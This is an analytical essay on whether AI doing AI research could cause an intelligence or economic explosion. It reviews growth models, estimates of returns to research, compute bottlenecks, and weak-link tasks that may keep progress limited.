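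Christiano, the AI safety researcher, objected in the discussion below Garfinkel's essay that growth must have sped up at some point. If output grew fivefold between AD 1 and 1700, the same growth rate over the previous 10,000 years would have multiplied it 13,000 times, far more than the real increase. He acknowledged that the argument is sensitive to the figures for the later period. If output only doubled between AD 1 and 1500, the implied earlier increase is 100-fold, which he found much more plausible. By Kremer's figures, population rose about 42-fold between 10,000 BC and AD 1, and errors in the data could account for much of the gap between 42-fold and 100-fold.

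Roodman replied that too much of the criticism concerned whether growth was exactly proportional to population, when any ε above zero leads to a singularity. He also accepted that growth may have accelerated in episodes, and that those episodes may all be in the past. Christiano concluded from history only that growth sometimes accelerates and may or may not do so soon, which is a weaker claim than either model implies.

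Modern data are much better, and they show no acceleration in productivity. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) finds that total factor productivity, which is output relative to the labour and capital that produce it, rises by roughly equal amounts each year. This is slower than exponential growth. For the more distant past, *Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2023) suggests that productivity also rose in a straight line, which became steeper around 1650, 1830 and 1930. This pattern fits occasional jumps better than a smooth hyperbola, although productivity leaves out the population growth that drove most of the early growth in output.

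### From people to machines

The case for applying this history to AI depends on the feedback loop between output and population, and doesn't require a perfect hyperbola. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* notes that the models that explain steady growth since 1880 also produce superexponential growth if more output leads to more people. AI could restore that link, because output can buy computers, which can run more AI workers. A reader of *1960 The Year The Singularity Was Cancelled* observed that AI systems can copy themselves, so human population growth need not be the main constraint.

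Kremer's equations need little change to describe AI. Companies would add machines until another one only just paid for itself, much as people multiplied until income fell to subsistence. The number of machines would then rise with technology, as population once did. Higher incomes wouldn't reduce the number of machines as they reduce birth rates, and a new machine could start work without the twenty years a person takes to grow up. But the need for chip factories and power plants would still limit growth.

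The analogy between population growth and AI is weaker when it comes to the range of work the new workers can do. A larger human population supplied more of every kind of labour, from farming to invention, and AI would have to be nearly as versatile to have the same effect on growth. If important tasks still needed people, a shortage of human workers could limit output even with a billion AI programmers, because the human population no longer rises with output.

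There is also little reason to apply the historical value of ε to AI. That value reflects scarce land, human reproduction and inventions that took centuries to spread. AI research has different bottlenecks, so its ε could be higher, lower or even negative. A date such as 2047 is therefore very weak evidence about when AI might cause explosive growth.

In comments on Garfinkel's essay, Christiano gives an example of how an acceleration might begin. Suppose an automated part of the economy doubles every one to two years. When it makes up 10% of world output, it adds about 5 percentage points to annual growth, and a year or two later it adds about 10. World growth would rise sharply even though the automated part had been growing exponentially all along. Christiano still thought this unlikely to count as a fast takeoff by his definition, partly because the automated sector would depend on the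 rest of the economy.

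## The software feedback loop and the returns it needs

For AI research, the value of ε depends on two opposing effects. Better software lets the same computers run more AI researchers, which speeds up progress. But researchers find the easiest improvements first, so each further improvement takes more work than the last. Good's intelligence explosion happens only if the first effect is stronger.

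### From human researchers to AI researchers

Economists often describe diminishing returns with an equation that Charles Jones introduced in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (1995):

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant that reflects how productive each researcher is.

The exponent λ, which is at most 1, measures the duplication of parallel effort. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by only about 52%, because some of them repeat one another's work or spend time coordinating. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, a fixed number of researchers produces half the original growth rate once A has quadrupled.

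With a fixed number of researchers, p is 1 − β, so any β above zero makes growth slower than exponential. Population growth can offset this, as in the models of economic history.

AI could supply researchers in another way. Suppose AI systems do all the research, A is the efficiency of their software and C is the available compute. Software that needs half as much compute lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so L = CA. Ord substitutes this into Jones's equation:

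dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

With C fixed, this has the familiar form dA/dt = kA^p, where p = 1 + λ − β and ε = λ − β. The ratio λ/β is the returns to research, r. Growth is hyperbolic if r is above 1, exponential if r is exactly 1, and slower than exponential if r is below 1.

The returns to research can also be defined more concretely as the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Eth and Davidson (2025), in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, illustrate this with an invented example. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and every two papers double software efficiency. After two months, the same hardware can therefore run two AI researchers.

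If the second doubling takes six papers and the third takes eighteen, the first three doublings last 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If each doubling takes only 50% more papers than the last, they last 2, 1.5 and 1.1 months, and efficiency reaches infinity after eight months. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress speeds up in the second because the number of researchers doubles while the number of papers needed rises by only 50%. The value of r is about 0.6 in the first case and about 1.7 in the second.

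### Growth near the threshold

The table shows how software efficiency grows from a starting level of 1 if λ is 0.6 and the first doubling takes six months.

| | r = 0.8 (β = 0.75) | r = 1 (β = 0.6) | r = 1.2 (β = 0.5) | r = 2 (β = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of each doubling relative to the last | 111% | 100% | 93% | 81% |
| Level after 1 year | 3.7 | 4 | 4.2 | 4.8 |
| Level after 2 years | 11 | 16 | 23 | 103 |
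| Level after 3 years | 29 | 64 | 170 | no finite value |
| Time to the singularity | never | never | 7.5 years | 2.7 years |

Crossing the threshold makes little difference at first. After a year, efficiency is about 12% higher at r = 1.2 than at r = 0.8.

The starting speed can matter much more. If r is 0.8 but the first doubling takes one month instead of six, efficiency rises about 270-fold in the first year. The hyperbola with r = 1.2 and a first doubling of six months takes more than five years to catch up.

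*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) reaches the same conclusion using a measure similar to an epidemic's reproduction number. The measure compares the strength of the feedback with how quickly further progress gets harder. When it is above 1, the effects of an improvement grow from one development cycle to the next. Higher research productivity can speed up progress without changing this number, so progress can be rapid without being self-amplifying. Progress can also become self-amplifying before anyone can see it accelerate.

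Eth and Davidson expect software progress to speed up suddenly once AI can do all AI research, because companies could then run many more researchers. They estimate that software efficiency now doubles about every six months, and guess that the doubling time could shorten to a month or two. If the first doubling takes a month and r is 0.7, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Efficiency rises about 30-fold in ten months, even though progress is slowing. They think this gain is roughly comparable to the yearly gain from better software and more hardware combined when they wrote in 2025. If r is 3, the next four doublings take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days, and the singularity comes less than three months after the start.

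These examples set λ to 1, so they ignore duplicated work. At r = 3 and λ = 0.6, each doubling takes 76% as long as the last, rather than 63%. Whether progress accelerates depends on r, but how strongly it accelerates also depends on λ.

### Falling research productivity

Past human research can provide an estimate of r, because steady growth requires the rising number of researchers to offset the rising difficulty of finding ideas. In Jones's equation, this happens when λ times the growth rate of research effort equals β times the growth rate of A. Rearranging gives

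r = λ/β = growth rate of A ÷ growth rate of research effort.

If efficiency triples every year while research effort doubles, the continuous growth rates are 1.10 and 0.69, and r is about 1.6.

The best-known evidence against a runaway loop is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). Bloom, Jones and colleagues found that research productivity, the growth rate achieved per researcher, has fallen in fields from agriculture to semiconductors. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years or so takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. With a fixed number of researchers, progress would have slowed sharply.

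Falling research productivity shows that β is above zero. But growth can still be hyperbolic if β is smaller than λ, and chips are a good example. Research effort rose 18-fold, or about four doublings, while the number of transistors on a chip doubled about twenty times over the same four decades or so, which puts r at about 5. Eth and Davidson cite similar figures for the cost of computing power, about 7 over the long run and 5 for the graphics chips used in AI, though they warn that both may be too high.

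In the economy as a whole, by contrast, research effort has grown faster than income per person, so r is below 1. Diminishing returns are much steeper in some fields than in others, so we can't tell from their existence alone whether AI research could lead to runaway growth.

### Estimates for software

Eth and Davidson collect estimates for several kinds of software, most of them from researchers at Epoch AI. The chess estimate comes from *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024). Three later papers focus on frontier AI companies: *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026). Tadepalli's model also covers partial automation.

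| Software | Estimate of r | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Chess engines | 0.8 | Eth and Davidson |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | Eth and Davidson |
| Image recognition | 1.4 (90% range 0.8 to 2.4) | Eth and Davidson |
| Reinforcement learning (data needed for training) | 1.6 | Eth and Davidson |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 | Eth and Davidson |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 | Eth and Davidson |
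| Language models, using OpenAI's staff and compute | about 0.96 (implied by the paper's inputs) | Ho and Whitfill |
| Frontier AI models | about 1 | Cunningham and colleagues |
| Frontier AI models | 1.07 (95% range 0.45 to 2.52) | Tadepalli |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but every range in the table extends well below 1. The image recognition estimate covers 2012 to 2022, when training efficiency doubled about every nine months. It measures research effort by the number of researchers in the field, so it doesn't account for any change in how good the average researcher was. It also measures the compute needed to train a system, whereas the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on the compute each one uses while working.

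The figure of 4 for algorithms in general is even less reliable. It comes from dividing a median efficiency gain of 28% a year on problems with large data sets by growth of about 7% a year in American programming jobs and computer science degrees. Most programmers don't invent algorithms, so their number is a poor measure of the relevant research effort.

For language models, Ho and Whitfill try two measures of research effort. The first, the number of published papers on language processing, gives a central estimate of r above 1, higher than for image recognition or reinforcement learning, but with a very wide range. This measure also leaves out ideas from other fields. For example, the Transformer, the design behind modern language models, uses connections inspired by work in computer vision.

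The second measure combines OpenAI's spending on compute, which grew about 3.7-fold a year from 2022 to 2025, with its number of employees, which grew about 2.3-fold a year. Ho and Whitfill guess that two-thirds of research spending goes to compute and assume that software efficiency triples each year. With these inputs, r is about 0.96.

This measure leaves out academic research that OpenAI also benefits from. Academic staff and computing power have probably grown more slowly than OpenAI's, so including them would raise r. Both measures also rely on average growth rates for software efficiency, which could hide a recent acceleration.

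Cunningham and colleagues arrive at a similar value more simply. They assume that software efficiency and research effort both triple each year, so r is 1. But they also list other estimates of efficiency growth, from 1.5-fold a year for small models to 10-fold for all software improvements together. If research effort still triples each year, these estimates give r values of about 0.4 and 2.1, respectively. The choice of efficiency measure alone can therefore change the predicted outcome from a fizzle to an explosion.

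Eth and Davidson raise their estimates of r for two reasons. First, the gains from better training are multiplied by improvements made after the main training run, such as fine-tuning and tools, and by methods that make a model run faster. They think this could increase r by up to a factor of two. Second, new capabilities might double it again. Their best guess is therefore an r of about 1 to 4. The direction of these adjustments seems reasonable, but nobody has measured their size.

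### The influence of growing compute

All the estimates for AI software come from years in which computing power was growing rapidly. Some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from larger experiments. Researchers may also have found easy improvements each time they reached a new scale, which they couldn't keep reaching with fixed hardware. Eth and Davidson therefore lower their range for r from 1–4 to 0.5–2 when hardware stays fixed.

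Some direct evidence supports this concern. Cunningham and colleagues cite work by Gundlach and colleagues (2025), who estimate that efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year for frontier-sized models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. Some improvements evidently help only in large training runs. In an extreme case, better algorithms would stop helping once they needed more training compute than was available, and AI capability would stall however much research followed.

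However, because AI companies expected to build larger models, they may have found algorithms that suit large training runs. If their hardware stopped growing, they might look for different improvements. The historical difference between small and large models would then exaggerate how much software progress depends on extra compute.

Ho and Whitfill show that estimates of r can depend heavily on how compute is treated. If compute accounts for two-thirds of research effort, doubling the number of AI researchers without adding compute for experiments raises research effort by only 26%. That assumption divides r by three, which reduces the OpenAI estimate to about 0.3 and puts all their central estimates below 1.

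Their correction could be too large or too small, because it depends on how easily researchers can make do with fewer experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, studied this at four AI companies from 2014 to 2024, and their two models gave conflicting results. More efficient software also reduces the compute each experiment needs, so researchers can run more experiments on the same hardware.

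Ho and Whitfill argue that experiments would now be more useful than further analysis of the same data. For example, a company could randomly assign compute budgets to researchers and compare how much each researcher improves the software. This would separate researchers' contribution from that of compute. However, testing whether the improvements work in the largest models would be very expensive.

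### How close current AI comes to the threshold

The condition that r must be above 1 applies when AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues adapt it to a company where people still do part of the work. A gain in software efficiency has to make AI more capable, the better AI has to add to research effort, and the added effort has to improve software efficiency again. Progress accelerates if the second efficiency gain is proportionally larger than the first.

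They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. They estimate that doubling software efficiency raises a model's score by about 4.5 points. If r is 1, the loop sustains itself only if those 4.5 points double research effort, which works out to about 15% more effort per point.

The best available comparison suggests that AI has not reached this threshold. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Studies from around that time did not clearly show that AI made engineers more productive. In a more recent survey, Anthropic's engineers reported that AI made them four times as productive. If the whole fourfold gain came from those 16 points, each point raised productivity by about 9%. Meeting the threshold would have required roughly a tenfold gain over the same 16 points.

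Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure very likely too high, which would put AI even further below the threshold. But 9% is an average over more than a year, and each new point may now add more than earlier ones did. They think it does, noting that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

The threshold also depends on r. If r is 2 instead of 1, each point needs to add only about 8%, and the survey would put Anthropic just above the threshold. If r is 0.5, each point needs to add about 31%. The calculation is therefore only weak evidence that the loop is not yet self-sustaining. In a note that METR (2026) published in July, Cunningham and Whitfill, who co-wrote the paper, call it a loose first draft. They discuss several possible bottlenecks but don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming, and they can't rule out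 a long and rapid acceleration.

Even if AI crosses the threshold, the acceleration may not last. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one. Even if that process eventually needed no compute, overall efficiency would only double. Cunningham and colleagues call such a temporary acceleration a growth spurt. They also consider that AI might become much better at improving algorithms without becoming much better at other work. AI research could then accelerate without a comparable effect on the economy.

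### How large and how fast

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, simulated what would happen once AI could do all AI research, with hardware held fixed. They drew uncertain inputs at random from ranges they considered plausible, with a central value of 1.2 for r. They estimate a 60% chance that software improvements would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and a 20% chance of compressing more than ten years into the same time. A year of progress here means what AI developers recently achieved in a year from better software and more compute combined.

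The size of the explosion depends heavily on how far software can improve before it reaches a limit. The hyperbola with r = 2 in the table above takes 2.3 years to reach a 1,000-fold improvement and 2.6 years to reach a million-fold one. If the limit were a million-fold instead of 1,000-fold, the explosion would last only about three and a half months longer but end a thousand times higher. In practice, growth would probably slow as it approached either limit, but the limit would still affect the final level much more than the duration.

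Nobody knows where that limit is. Davidson and Houlden's estimate comes from interviews in which people guessed how far AI efficiency could improve beyond that of the human brain. In an online discussion of the paper, one of the two agreed with the criticism that their range was much too narrow and that a wider one would make very dramatic explosions more likely. Extending the range downward too would make small explosions more likely. The 20% estimate for ten years of progress in one year is therefore less reliable than it might seem coming from a simulation.

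### More AI workers or more intelligent ones

Ord points out that these equations describe growth in the number of AI researchers, not in their intelligence, so he calls the result a labour explosion. When A doubles, a company can run twice as many AI researchers, but each is no more capable than before.

Many weak researchers may not be able to replace a good one. Ho and Whitfill note that even infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, would arguably have little effect on the world. This problem doesn't arise in the equations because they are based on the assumption that AI can already do all the research.

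Ord regards the labour explosion as something of a lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent and would presumably choose the best combination. But current estimates of r aren't necessarily a lower bound, because they may be too high for other reasons, such as the growth in compute.

Including intelligence could change r in either direction. A more intelligent researcher might be worth far more than several extra copies, which would raise r. However, Ho and Whitfill think intelligence may have grown much more slowly than effective compute, so using it to measure research output would lower r. To compare gains in intelligence with extra copies, Eth and Davidson count a new capability as a doubling if it adds as much useful thinking as doubling the number of copies would. Applying that definition requires knowing how many extra copies a given gain in intelligence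 is worth, and there is very little data on this.

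## Complementary tasks and the share of research that AI can do

As long as people still do some of the research, an AI system that improves only at tasks it could already do may not speed up research very much overall. In METR's *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026), Cunningham and Whitfill call the step from more capable AI to faster algorithmic progress the most uncertain part of the feedback loop.

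### Weak links

Suppose an AI company has one team that writes code and another that chooses which experiments to run, and both jobs matter equally. If the coders become 100 times as productive and nothing else changes, the research speedup depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. Research speeds up 10-fold if σ is 1, about 2-fold if σ is 0.5, and barely at all if σ is close to zero.

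Tasks are complements when σ is below 1. At σ = 0.5, even infinitely productive coders would only double the pace. Similarly, if two teams work on a project one after the other and each needs a week, making the first team's work instant cuts the total from two weeks to one. Economists call the tasks that limit the overall pace "weak links".

Over time, weak links produce the Baumol effect, which the economist William Baumol described in 1967. When productivity grows quickly in an industry, as it has in farming and manufacturing, its products become cheap and the industry shrinks as a share of the economy. Slower industries make up a growing share and hold back overall growth. Computing shows how strong the effect can be. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) points out that he carries about 100 million times as many transistors in his pocket as he could have in the early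 1970s. But prices fell so fast that computing still earns only a few percent of American income.

### How weak links slow economic growth

Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019), use this effect to explain how automation could continue for two centuries without making growth explode. In their main example, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks each year, and people concentrate on the shrinking set that remains. If σ is 0.5 and that fraction is 1%, income grows by about 2% a year in the long run.

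The share of tasks that people do shrinks toward zero in this example, but workers still earn about two-thirds of all income, because the few tasks they still do are essential and expensive. An economy can therefore come very close to full automation and still grow only exponentially.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, put numbers on the argument, with σ set at 0.3. They first imagine that AI becomes infinitely productive at some tasks while everything else stays the same. If those tasks make up a share s of all costs, output is multiplied by

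(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Software makes up about 2% of American output, so infinite productivity in software would raise output by only about 1%. Infinite productivity in all cognitive work would raise output by less than 20%, assuming that work makes up a third of output. These results depend heavily on σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks. At σ = 0.5, the gain is 2% for software and 50% for all cognitive work, and at σ = 0.75 the gains are 6% and 238%.

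Larger gains come from moving more tasks from people to machines. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if automation had stopped in 1950, American business would have lost at least 87% of its productivity growth since then. Machines get better at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people do, so each task starts to improve faster once it is automated. The estimate relies on ChatGPT's classification of which tasks machines did in which year, a step that Jones and Tonetti call heroic. If automation went half as fast as that classification implies, the minimum gap between machine and human improvement rates in American business falls from 3.6 percentage points to 0.1.

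In their simulations, automation speeds up the discovery of new ideas, which in turn speeds up automation. If machines keep improving at the rate typical of American business, yearly growth rises from 2% to 2.5% by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% in 2030 and approaches 10% in 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. In newer simulations that Charles Jones presented in May 2026, the fast case reaches 13% in 2040.

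The fast case corresponds roughly to a hyperbola with p = 2.06 and an initial growth rate of 4.2%. The formula t* = 1/(εg) puts the singularity about 23 years after the start, but the full simulation takes nearly 40 because the weak links have to be automated first. In the slow case, the exponent is 0.95, so there is no singularity. Growth still climbs toward 19% a year, but so slowly that income in 2060 is only 13% higher than if growth had stayed at 2%.

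*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) traces much of the disagreement between the two groups to how seriously they take weak links. But people who accept the framework can still disagree about how fast AI will take over tasks. Bayesian Investor expects automation to come earlier than Jones does, and so forecasts growth of at least 30% by 2040, more than double Jones's fastest case (*Weak links and limits to economic growth*, 2026). The computer industry's past is a reasonable guide to the pace of automation if AI resembles earlier technologies, but not if AI can learn many different tasks at once.

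### The ceiling on a research speed-up

Weak links should slow an AI company less than they slow the economy as a whole, because people can switch tasks more easily within a company. A researcher who no longer has to write code can spend the day designing experiments, but a programmer can't easily become a nurse.

The tasks AI can't do still limit the speed of research. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, shows that a 1% improvement in AI's productivity speeds up research by 1% multiplied by AI's share of the research budget. Suppose the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is 0.5, and AI does half the tasks at the same cost as people. AI then takes half the budget, so a 1% improvement speeds up research by 0.5%. Once AI is 100 times as cost-effective, it takes only 9% of the budget, and another 1% improvement adds just 0.09%. Further improvements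 can regain their earlier effect only if AI takes on new tasks.

Tadepalli uses this idea to model an AI company with a fixed number of researchers and chips. Capability, written α, is the share of research tasks that AI can do. Efficiency is how much work a unit of compute does on those tasks, so it determines how much AI labour the company has. In this model, a huge number of weak AI researchers can't make up for a task that none of them can do.

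Suppose first that AI labour is unlimited. The tasks AI can do no longer hold anything up, so people determine the pace. Their work now goes further for two reasons:

- They can leave AI's tasks alone and concentrate on the remaining share, 1 − α. Each of those tasks gets 1/(1 − α) times as much human labour.
- The other tasks have stopped being weak links. This multiplies output by (1 − α)^(−σ/(1−σ)), which is Jones and Tonetti's formula with shares of tasks in place of shares of cost.

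Multiplying the two gives the ceiling on the gain in research capacity:

(1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ))

If AI can do half the tasks and σ is 0.3, the ceiling is 2.7. If the researchers had to stay in their old jobs, the ceiling would be about 1.3.

When AI labour is limited, research capacity stays below the ceiling. If a company has L human researchers and AI labour equal to X researchers, and σ is 0.5, its capacity is

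R = 1/(α²/X + (1 − α)²/L)

This holds until AI can do a share X/(L + X) of the tasks. Beyond that point, AI labour alone would be spread too thinly, so people help with AI's tasks and capacity is L + X. The table shows the gain in capacity when AI labour is 100 times human labour.

| Share of tasks AI can do | σ near 0 | σ = 0.5 | σ near 1 | Ceiling at σ = 0.5 with unlimited AI labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
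| 20% | 1.25 | 1.6 | 4.1 | 1.6 |
| 50% | 2 | 4 | 20 | 4 |
| 90% | 10 | 55 | 87 | 100 |
| 99% | 100 | 101 | 101 | 10,000 |

Complementary tasks can produce a hockey stick even without a feedback loop. Suppose σ is 0.5 and AI takes over another 10% of all tasks each year. Research capacity rises by 23% in the first year, 43% in the fifth and 156% in the ninth. The curve bends upward even on a logarithmic axis, although automation proceeds at a constant rate. Capacity rises by another 83% in the tenth year and then stays at 101, the size of the combined workforce.

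A lower σ makes the curve bend later and more sharply. When σ is near 0, capacity is only 10 times its original level at 90% automation, and rises another 10-fold by 99%. When σ is near 1, automating half the tasks is enough for a 20-fold gain. The end point is almost the same in all three cases, so a small gain at 50% automation is poor evidence that the gain at 99% will be small.

Progress speeds up by less than capacity grows, because researchers duplicate one another's work. If λ is 0.6, a 55-fold gain in capacity makes progress about 11 times as fast.

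### Two conditions for an explosion

The table keeps AI labour fixed and raises capability by assumption. In the full model, research improves both. Tadepalli finds that a software intelligence explosion then requires two kinds of returns to be above 1:

- **Efficiency returns** are the r of the software feedback loop, measured by the cost of running AI rather than training it.
- **Capability returns** are the number of times the ceiling doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

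High returns of one kind can't make up for low returns of the other. If AI can do half the tasks, doubling its labour from 100 to 200 times human labour raises research capacity by only 0.5%, because people still have to do the other half. If AI labour stays at 100 times human labour, new capabilities can never raise capacity above 101 times that of humans alone. In the long run, the lower of the two returns determines whether progress accelerates and how strongly.

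Neither condition requires AI to do all the research at any date. At σ = 0.5, the ceiling doubles each time the human share of tasks falls by 29%. It is 100 when people do 10% of the tasks, 10,000 when they do 1%, and a million when they do 0.1%. People always do some of the work, but their share can shrink fast enough for the ceiling to rise faster than ideas get harder to find.

In Aghion and colleagues' steady-growth case, the human share falls at a constant rate. Here it falls faster and faster, because faster research makes AI more capable, so it takes over the remaining tasks at an increasing rate. If AI could never do some fixed set of tasks, the ceiling would stop rising and the explosion would end.

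### What recent data imply

To estimate efficiency returns, Tadepalli compares how fast AI becomes cheaper to run with how fast research staff grows. AI's efficiency at a fixed task rises about 2.5-fold a year, and staff at frontier companies grows about 2.4-fold. Dividing the first continuous growth rate by the second gives his estimate of r, 1.07. The efficiency figure draws on four sources, whose estimates range from growth of about 9% a year to a 3.2-fold annual rise.

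Capability returns are harder to estimate because nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks and who does them. Tadepalli uses the time horizon instead and assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that are longer. Since 2023, the horizon has doubled about every 131 days, and he attributes 46% of that growth to better software. The estimate also requires working out how much research consists of longer tasks.

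For this he assumes a Pareto tail, meaning that above some task length, the share of research hours spent on longer tasks falls by the same factor each time the length doubles. The parameter k determines how fast it falls. With his estimate of k = 1.31, each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over 60% of the work that still needs people. Together with a σ of 0.61, taken from a model of the whole economy, this estimate gives capability returns of 3.45, with a 95% range of 0.60 to 8.22.

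Tadepalli then draws all the inputs at random from ranges he considers plausible. Both returns are above 1 in 49% of the draws. He says 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because he chose the ranges to span the published evidence. In 37% of draws only the capability condition holds, and in 7% only the efficiency condition does. He concludes that efficiency is the more likely bottleneck, and that measuring it precisely would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs in the model.

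The conclusion about capability depends on the assumption that the tail is Pareto, which has little support in the data. If the tail were Pareto, k would be about the same wherever the tail began, but in METR's set of tasks with measured human completion times, k more than doubles as the starting point moves from one hour to four. The last two columns use Tadepalli's central values for the other inputs, first with his σ and then with Jones and Tonetti's.

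| Tail starts at | Tasks in the tail | k | Capability returns at σ = 0.61 | Capability returns at σ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 27 | 0.52 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| 2 hours | 19 | 0.73 | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| 4 hours | 15 | 1.31 | 3.5 | 1.9 |

Tadepalli uses the four-hour estimate, which is based on 15 tasks. The longest took people 18.5 hours, and only 5 of the 31 tasks thought to take eight hours or more have measured times. Research also includes projects that last for months. Leaving these out makes long tasks look rarer than they are, which raises k and therefore the capability returns.

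His two checks on k also have problems. One uses real programming jobs and gives 1.87, but the study asked developers for jobs that would take at most two hours. The other uses GDPval, a set of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, and gives 1.34. That figure describes how tasks are distributed by length, but the model uses the distribution of hours. In a Pareto distribution, the index for hours is lower by exactly 1 because longer tasks account for more of the hours. GDPval would then imply a k of 0.34 and capability returns of about 0.9, which is too low for an explosion.

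So capability may limit progress as much as efficiency does. The model also leaves out the compute that experiments need, and it counts superhuman skill at a task only as greater efficiency. It could therefore miss an important constraint on progress and an important source of acceleration.

### Picking the low apples first

Tadepalli's model assumes that a task AI can do stays equally useful however often AI does it. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, drop this assumption. They compare possible improvements to apples on a tree. People can reach every apple but pick slowly. An AI agent, meaning a system that works on its own, picks quickly but reaches only the lower branches. If h is the share of apples within its reach, the share left on the tree is

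h·e^(−(H + G)) + (1 − h)·e^(−H)

Here H is the amount of picking that people have done and G the amount that agents have done, each adjusted for picking speed.

Suppose the agent can reach 60% of the apples (h = 0.6) and people haven't picked any yet. However long the agent runs, the other 40% remain. When people take over, each month of their work removes the same percentage of the remaining apples as it would have without the agent. Progress therefore jumps once and then returns to its old pace. A better model can reach higher and produce another jump, but running the old one twice as long adds almost nothing. Counting agents as extra researchers would therefore overstate their contribution.

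In practice the jumps might be hard to see. Companies release models often, and human discoveries can open up new easy improvements for agents, which the simple model ignores.

When AI does AI research, the tasks it completes help make the next generation more capable. This loop sustains itself if enough useful research tasks lie just beyond the AI's current ability. In terms of the time horizon, each doubling has to improve AI research enough to more than double the next generation's horizon. This condition can hold at one level of difficulty and fail at a slightly higher one, so an acceleration could begin and then stall when too few new tasks come within the AI's ability.

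Evidence from early 2026 showed agents finding real but mostly shallow improvements. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent adjust the training of a small language model for about two days. The agent tried about 700 changes and found about 20 that helped, which together cut training time by 11%. Many were changes to existing settings, and Karpathy said they were not yet groundbreaking research.

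In a public contest to train a similar model as fast as possible, two AI-assisted entries saved about 1.2% and 0.9% of the training time, while Muon, a training method that people invented during the contest, saved 21%. Cunningham and Shetty loosely estimate that agents could advance such problems as much as a professional could in a week to a month. Stronger models have appeared since, so these results don't show how much current models can do.

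### Which tasks might need people longest

Three skills are often suggested as the last weak links. The first is research taste, the ability to choose problems and experiments that will lead to useful results. The second is judging work that has no clear test of success. The third is learning on the job, or getting better at a particular problem while working on it.

All three fit badly into a model that ranks tasks by length. Choosing between two research directions may take an experienced scientist ten minutes, but it could still be harder for AI than a week of programming. METR's tasks mostly don't involve such work, because they have clear goals and automatic scoring. They average 3.2 on METR's 16-point scale for messiness, and none scores above 8. A time horizon of several days on these tasks therefore doesn't show that AI can do everything a researcher does in several days.

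AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a July keynote at a machine learning conference, makes the case that some human skills will still be needed. The speaker, who leads a Princeton team that evaluates AI agents, argued that AI is much better at work whose results can be checked than at other work. As AI takes over building systems, people spend more of their effort deciding what to build and judging whether it is any good. The speaker also suggested, as a hypothesis that needs testing, that people improve their mental picture of a problem as they work on it and that AI systems can't yet do this.

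By the speaker's rough estimate, writing and debugging code was only about a third of software engineers' work to begin with. The rest is working out what customers need and taking responsibility for the finished product. If AI could do all of that third but nothing else, the ceiling formula gives a maximum speed-up of 1.8 times at σ = 0.3 and 2.3 times at σ = 0.5. A company could therefore have AI write nearly all its code and still be far from explosive growth.

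Reliability may be another weak link. The Princeton team tested models released over about two years and found that accuracy rose sharply, while reliability improved by only five or ten percentage points. Their measure includes whether an agent gives consistent results and whether it can tell when it has failed. If it can't tell, someone has to check its work, and checking is one of the tasks that AI does poorly.

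Charles Jones gives two examples of how hard the last tasks can be to automate. In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists. There are more radiologists today, and they earn more, because, as Jones notes, they do much more than read scans. Self-driving cars have taken more than twenty years to develop since a 2005 desert race for driverless vehicles. In research, Jones expects people to keep deciding which hypotheses to test.

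The strongest part of the keynote's case has already weakened. The speaker said AI seemed nowhere near great feats of scientific creativity, with a few exceptions in narrow areas such as problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Those exceptions have multiplied quickly, and by late 2026 AI had solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. But proofs can be checked, so this success is weaker evidence that AI can choose what to study or judge an unclear experimental result.

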